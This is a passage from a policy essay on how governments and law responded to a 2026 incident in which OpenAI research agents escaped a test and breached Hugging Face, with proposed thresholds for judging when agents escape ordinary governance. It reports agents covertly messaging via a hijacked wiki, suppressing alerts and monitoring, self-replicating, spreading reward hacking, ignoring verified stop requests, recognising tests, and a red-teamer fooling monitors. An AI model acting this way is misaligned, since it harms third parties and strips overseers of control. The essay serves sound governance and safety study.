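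The order by itself is fairly mild. When it was still a rumour, Narayanan and Kapoor placed it low on their scale and thought that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. The export-control action appears to have all three marks. Export controls usually restrict the maker in advance because of what a foreign buyer might do with a product. Here the executive branch used them to decide which AI models a company could offer. Secrecy makes this worse, because companies and courts can't hold a government to rules they can't read. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

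Both measures came before the July breach. Access before release would have done little to prevent it, because the 30-day period is counted back from a planned release date, and most of the agents ran on a model that had none.

### Investigations and lawsuits

After the breach, officials mostly used powers they already had. In August, 15 states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

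In September a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management opened an investigation, as Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August technical report, according to CyberScoop. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Hawley argued that developers should be liable under a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it."

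The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also reportedly plans to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials shows how officials can extend an old law to a new problem. The FTC has no special power over escaped agents, but it can investigate whether a company's safety promises were true. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which examined the breach. Checking an evaluator's independence is reasonable, but outsiders may be less willing to investigate AI companies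 if doing so exposes them to a federal investigation.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal category for things that endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to change how OpenAI works and to take any profits from its risky practices. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

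Florida made a more precautionary request. On 28 September, its attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request was part of a lawsuit mainly about harm to young people.

| Response | Acts before harm occurs? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
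|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order on access before release | Yes | Slightly | Partly |
| FTC and Senate investigations | No | No | No |
| California's lawsuit | Partly | No | No |
| Florida's request | Yes | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are debatable, but the actions that followed the breach are clearly more ordinary than those that came before it. One reason is that OpenAI was running its own agents in July, and nobody had misused them. Narayanan and Kapoor devised their second mark for cases of misuse, where banning a model punishes its maker for what a criminal might do. A restriction on OpenAI's tests would instead fall on the party responsible. A rule on how developers test agents would therefore be less extraordinary than a ban on releasing the same models.

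Governments quickly applied their ordinary methods to OpenAI, but these have so far had limited effect. When California sued four months after the breach, no regulator or court had announced a fine, judgment or injunction over it. OpenAI made its main safety changes voluntarily and published much of the evidence investigators are now using.

### When a developer must report

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no US federal law requires developers to report incidents or disclose their internal models, so investigators may never hear of an incident. Some states do require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual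 revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These laws lack the third mark because elected legislatures passed them and a duty to report restricts a company very little.

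California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only if it meets the law's definition. The Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of SB 53 alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without triggering the reporting deadline.

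The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished products, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding.

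OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Commission's AI Office, but not its agents' attack on RubyGems in May. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they made about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

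The code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied. The wiki was still an important warning, because agents were communicating through a channel that nobody had authorised, and the same behaviour later helped hundreds of them attack Hugging Face. Aviation rules require reports of near misses because they can warn of later accidents.

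The episode also shows a weakness in relying on resilience. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but nobody monitors a dormant wiki for intrusions.

Another difficulty is that the AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies to a model that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment and got out. The Commission says internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it will assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, says this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty.

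The EU's reporting duty may have applied to the Hugging Face incident partly by luck. A small share of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the reporting duty, including the part played by the unreleased research model. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting at all.

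The AI Office can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also requested information from more than 30 AI companies. But when the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report, the office had not announced any enforcement step over the wiki.

### Proposals to close the gaps

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Law & AI wants certain events to be reportable even if they cause no harm. These include a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, a model bypassing its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to unreleased model weights. Officials could add new kinds of event without waiting for the legislature.

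SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and public data don't show whether OpenAI's research model passed that threshold. The institute also proposes requiring developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training, and to keep evidence for five years. The state would be able to demand records and testimony, much as air accident investigators can.

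For the EU, the institute suggests clearer definitions and a duty to report incidents involving internal models that foreseeably affect Europe. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators often do. This protection would encourage honesty, but it should be narrow. A company that promptly reports an attack deserves credit for doing so, but it should still be held responsible for ignoring earlier alarms.

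Broader reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites an account that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in their experiments. Most of these presumably did no harm, but the small AI Office would still have to sort through them. A list of specific events would help, because developers could report an escape from a sealed environment immediately and count minor faults in a quarterly summary.

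Reports also arrive after the event, so MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research, setting out how companies must run dangerous experiments. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) similarly calls for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Such rules are probably the most direct way to address the exemption for testing. They would be precautionary, but the July breach is evidence that the danger is real, and legislatures could adopt them in the normal way.

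### "Rogue" agents and company decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press in November, that words such as "rogue" make a company's failures look like a mystery about machines. An investigation into why a model misbehaved may help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it. They think investigators should instead treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards and start with what managers knew and decided.

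Nguyen and colleagues' timeline strongly supports their case. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, two days before OpenAI resumed the tests, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to their message-board server. After confirming that its models were involved, OpenAI took three more days to shut down the research models, and on 29 July it found one copy still running. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning to that discovery. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

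Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar complaint in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. Klonick (2026) adds in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

California has adopted much of this argument. In its complaint, the state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But it also alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and often took deceptive or destructive actions to finish a task. The state needs evidence of this behaviour to show that the tests were reckless. Investigators therefore have good reason to study both the agents' behaviour and the managers' decisions, and Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that studying the agents distracts from what the managers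 decided.

The harder cases will come after companies have fixed the obvious faults. A fault-based rule, which requires only reasonable care against foreseeable harm, is enough to hold a company liable if it ignored warnings. But a company that had sealed its test environment, watched it closely and acted on every alert might owe nothing if its agents escaped by a method no one had foreseen.

Criminal law has a similar gap, because computer-crime statutes generally require intent and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls the result "a crime in substance but not in law" and proposes a new corporate offence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that prosecutors test existing federal law and that Congress extend it to companies that recklessly cause unauthorised access through agents. Both proposals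 would cover a company that ignored warnings, but neither would help people harmed by the agents of a company that had been careful.

Porcaro (2026) proposes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that developers should pay for the damage their AI causes even when they have been careful. American law already applies this rule to some especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this group because nobody can remove all the risk it creates for computer systems.

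The difference affects which tests a company chooses to run. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but a test still has a 1% chance of letting agents escape and do $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000. If the test is worth $300,000 to the developer, a fault-based rule lets it go ahead and leaves other people with the risk. Under Porcaro's rule, the developer would expect to lose $200,000 and so have a reason to cancel the test or find a safer one.

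But even this rule would have cost OpenAI little in July, because the known damage was modest. A court order could do more. Liu reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order rather than money. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

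## Evidence that would show agents had escaped ordinary governance

After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected that any version of the normal-technology view that survives such events is a truism. If the view still holds when agents break out of a test and attack another company, it may amount only to the claim that people can control AI except when they can't, which would give a government no reason to prefer one policy to another.

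Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by pointing out that two worldviews can contradict each other and still seem tautological to the people who hold them. But this shows only that somebody disagrees with them. A better reply is that their guide also makes a claim that could easily be false, namely that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

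Their rivals have also struggled to say what near-term evidence would settle the matter. In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future but found none, according to their joint statement in Asterisk. Both camps want measurements that would show in advance which is right, and they said they were working on some.

The five conditions are one way to make the claim testable, because each can fail in a way people can observe. The table adds a sixth condition for agents that people could stop but can no longer do without.

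| What governance needs | What would count against it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone answerable | An agent does harm and nobody can find its operator | Three serious cases in a year, each unsolved after 90 days |
| Limits that hold | Agents keep getting past limits after repairs | Three escapes in a year past the same kind of limit, each after an outsider has checked the repair |
| Visible failures | Victims notice failures before operators do | More than half of a year's serious incidents |
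| Tests that predict | Agents do things in use that tests missed | Serious misconduct ten times as common as tests predicted, for three models in a row |
| The ability to stop | An operator tries to stop an agent and can't | One agent that runs for a month against its operator's full effort |
| The ability to do without | People keep an unsafe agent because they depend on it | One essential service that keeps such an agent for a month |

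These numbers are judgements, and others could reasonably choose stricter ones. Choosing them before the event matters more than how strict they are, since almost anything can seem expected afterwards.

An incident is also more informative if the operator was using the controls that experts already recommended. OpenAI had left several of them off in July, so the breach is weak evidence about whether those controls work. But ordinary governance includes getting companies to use controls, so if companies still leave them off after lawsuits and fines, governance has failed even if every control works.

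### Agents without an operator

An agent could escape its operator by copying itself onto computers the operator doesn't control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Each model was told to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent.

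Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model called Qwen instead. Their success rates rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of attempts. A small version of Qwen that runs on a single high-end chip also copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one trial it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

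The percentages leave out attempts that the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, so it succeeded in only 15% of the total. The researchers also made the targets easy by giving each one a common kind of flaw, no defences, and a chip powerful enough to run the copy. Most computers lack such a chip.

Even a model that can copy itself may never try to without an instruction. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents get ordinary jobs, such as spreading work evenly across a group of servers set up like a real company's, and researchers record whether the agents copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that in 2025 work of this kind, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. But a human engineer might also start another copy of a program to cope with a surge in traffic, so the result may be better evidence of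 loose permissions than of a wish to escape.

Copies multiply only if each one makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At a 6% success rate, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines to produce one successor on average. Defenders could therefore stop the spread without catching every copy, either by finding copies quickly or by leaving few suitable machines exposed. At an 81% success rate, a copy would need only one or two targets, and defenders would have much less time to remove it.

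These are all laboratory results. In the best-known real case, the July breach, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack nine days after it began. That is well within 90 days, but it depended on OpenAI searching its own records and admitting its agents were involved.

### Limits that fail after repair

A first escape shows that a limit was weak. Ordinary governance allows for weak limits and relies on people to repair them, so repairs that don't last would be the more worrying sign.

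At least one agent has escaped since OpenAI tightened its controls in the summer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September through a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through, and an employee took three more minutes to acknowledge it. An automatic stop should then have halted the training, but it failed, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

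This falls short of the threshold, and OpenAI noticed the problem in minutes, compared with weeks in the summer. But two safeguards, the filter and the automatic stop, failed together only ten weeks after the breach of Hugging Face.

Repairs may also become harder to get right as agents become more persistent. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out. Suppose a limit stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. A model that tries once has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If it tries 1,000 times and each attempt is independent, its chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Closing one gap does little against such a model if it can find others.

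### Who notices first

Outsiders first exposed the summer's two best-known incidents, the breach of Hugging Face and the takeover of the German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, so thousands of new posts would have been obvious to anyone watching. In a third incident, in September, OpenAI's own monitor raised the alarm. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often outsiders are the first to expose a problem.

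METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection, is more reassuring. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone, and in five, its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

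METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests. Most of the rest come from companies' published documents, and METR believes most of those cases happened in real use. A company can report only what it has noticed, so the collection is likely to leave out the best-hidden cases. The collection also makes Anthropic, the most open company, look worst, because 21 cases come from its own reports. METR doesn't rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much more serious incidents.

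The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK AI Security Institute, collects incident reports from users. It counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). By August it had recorded more than 1,600 for the year (Eastern Eye, 2026). The observatory relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers, so it counts only incidents that somebody notices, recognises as important and writes about publicly.

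That makes the total too low, but the rise is still unreliable, because more people were using agents in July and news of the breach gave them a reason to report odd behaviour. The count also includes agents that lied or ignored an instruction, which falls far short of escaping governance. A rate, such as serious incidents per million tasks, would be much more useful, but only the companies that run the models know how many tasks there were.

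Investigators can estimate how many incidents nobody has found by having two groups search the same records independently. Suppose a company's monitors find 60 incidents in a month of logs, and outside reviewers find 20, of which 12 are already on the company's list. Since the monitors found 12 of the reviewers' 20, they seem to catch about 60% of incidents, so the true total is probably around 100. The two lists together contain 68, which leaves about 32 that both searches missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are so well hidden that neither search could find them.

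### Behaviour that tests miss

Tests are less useful if a model can recognise them and behaves better when it does. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. To find out whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test, researchers have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

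Tests can also mislead because they usually examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads among them. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and an agent could report the fault instead. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. Only 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work.

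A developer who tested these agents one at a time would expect about 70 of 1,000 to cheat. If all 1,000 had seen an accepted cheat, about 940 would cheat, more than 13 times as many. That would meet the tenfold threshold if the misconduct were serious and happened in real use.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. When agents read in a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share who copied it fell only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A company that finds a cheat should probably remove it from the shared record as well as reject it, though Vaid hasn't yet tested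 this.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. But when the networks started a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but a new agent given only their notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual. Starting with new agents and an empty record may therefore be a good remedy.

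About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so we can't tell from the results how often teams of agents cheat at work. The results do show that a certificate based on testing one agent may be a poor guide to how a team behaves. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had already influenced one another in July, outside any planned experiment.

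### Stopping an agent

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether agents stop when told to. The researchers took 150 recorded tasks and work sessions and inserted a request to stop at one of ten points. They used six requests, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget had nearly run out. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

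Agents failed to comply with requests to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some agents checked the signature, confirmed that the request was genuine and kept working anyway. Many said they wanted to finish the task. Other failures were less worrying, because a number of agents agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

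In runs without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. Not all such refusals to stop should be treated as defiance, because an agent that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid a false stop request in files the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one. Operators need an agent that stops only for the right person, and that is harder to build than an agent that always stops.

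Biyani and colleagues built some of the tests from real developers' conversations, and outside judges found these harder to recognise as tests. If models behaved well only when they recognised a test, they should have done worse on these tests. Qwen and one other model did worse on them than on one of the standard benchmarks, a third did better, and four models complied every time.

An agent that refuses to stop in such a test has only produced text, and the operator can still end the program. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes this point and adds that shutdown experiments show resistance is possible without showing that it is common. METR also gives little weight to such artificial demonstrations, and looks at what agents could do against a company trying to stop them.

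METR studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

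The agent in the September incident was hard to stop, but the incident lasted hours, not a month, and the agent isn't known to have resisted. The automatic stop didn't work. Some politicians want to require better ones. Stan describes a bill in Congress that would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and an order by California's governor to develop a "kill switch" and check regularly that it works. The checks may matter more than the legal power, because large models run in data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the company may not control all of those data centres.

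### Agents that people can't do without

A company may be able to switch an agent off easily but depend on it too much to do so. A manager at a company that runs twelve care homes can stop its purchasing agent with one click, and the residents will still get their lunch if the company employs a buyer who knows the suppliers. But if the company dismissed its buyers two years ago, the manager may leave a faulty agent running because stopping it could leave residents without meals.

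So far, AI developers have been able to pause their own research. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks in the summer, according to a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, and after the September incident it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Customers have also coped with short withdrawals. When people lost access to Anthropic's two best models for 19 days in June, they could use older models or another company's.

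These cases provide little evidence of how a service would cope if it had to give up agents altogether. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months because airlines had other aircraft to fly. Grounding every airliner at once would be much harder. A single fault might likewise affect agents from different companies at once, because almost all popular agents rely on models from three developers.

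Organisations could measure their dependence cheaply by switching their agents off for a day and recording how much work continues, much as hospitals test their backup generators. The care company might find that it can order food by telephone but no longer has a list of residents' allergies outside the agent's memory. A regulator could require these tests for banks, hospitals and power companies, and would then learn of any such dependence before it had to choose between leaving an unsafe agent running and shutting down the service.

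### How far an event should change people's minds

People who disagree about AI often look at the same incident and become more confident in what they already thought. Bayes' rule lets them check whether they should. They multiply their prior odds that governance is failing by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if governance is failing divided by its probability if governance is working. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

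Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that ordinary governance is failing (odds of 1 to 4). Then agents break into a company and people end the attack within days, as in the July attack, which Dubach says lasted about four and a half days. Such a breach might have an 80% chance of happening in a year if governance is failing and a 60% chance if it is working, because even good governance doesn't prevent every accident. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or 4/3, so the odds rise only to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

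If an operator tried to stop an agent and failed for a month, that would be far stronger evidence of failing governance than a long list of brief escapes. Such an event might have a 0.2 chance of happening in a year if governance is failing, but only 0.005 if it is working. Because it is 40 times as likely under failing governance, seeing it would raise the odds that governance is failing from 1:4 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

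A year in which no agent runs out of control for a month would be only weak evidence that governance is working. Such a year has a probability of 0.8 if governance is failing and 0.995 if it is working, so the odds of failure would fall from 1:4 to about 1:5. No agent has yet run out of control for a month, but that would probably also be true in the early years of a failure.

The result depends heavily on numbers that are hard to justify. If the chance of an agent that nobody could stop for a month were 0.05 under working governance instead of 0.005, the same event would move the odds only to even. This is a good reason to write the numbers down in advance. Someone who had given a breach like July's a 0.1 chance under working governance would now have to raise their odds that agents had escaped it from 1:4 to 2:1.

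Kapoor and Narayanan have admitted to overconfidence, which suggests that in 2025 they would have thought such a breach fairly unlikely, though they did expect early warnings of this kind. Their theory isn't a truism if events can make it more or less likely, and the events of July appear to have done some of both. We could better judge how much if they and their critics had agreed on the probabilities beforehand.

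### Evidence that would arrive too late

The most convincing evidence is also the least useful for prevention. An agent that had run for a month against its operator's wishes might already have copied itself widely or done irreversible damage. A government that insisted on such proof would get it only after ordinary governance had stopped working.

Earlier evidence is weaker, but people can collect it without waiting for harm. For example, they can compare how long an operator takes to stop an agent with how long an agent needs to get out of reach. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent in September. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, a small model took 11 minutes longer than that to copy itself onto three machines in turn. The targets there were easy and the September agent wasn't trying to copy itself, but the comparison still gives reason for concern about slow stops.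 Developers could run surprise drills several times a year and report their stopping times to a regulator.

AI developers could also find weaknesses and possible remedies without an actual incident by paying people to attack their defences. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

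Cloud companies could also look for powerful chips running models that no paying customer has asked for. They are better placed than AI developers to notice an agent that has left its developer's computers, although they would need rules on how closely they may inspect their customers' work. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their agent-testing project into an early-warning system that shows when agents become able to transform a particular field. That would help people decide when to recheck the controls, but it wouldn't show whether the controls work.

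METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the four developers, is the nearest thing to a regular inspection. It reports that the companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored those models. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

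The companies in METR's study could leave at any time without the public knowing, and could remove private information from the report. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't fully defend and that wasn't central to its findings. It also says its work depends on good relations with the companies. A public body with an air accident investigator's powers could demand the results of shutdown drills, search logs for incidents a company had missed, and publish its findings even if the company wanted to withdraw.
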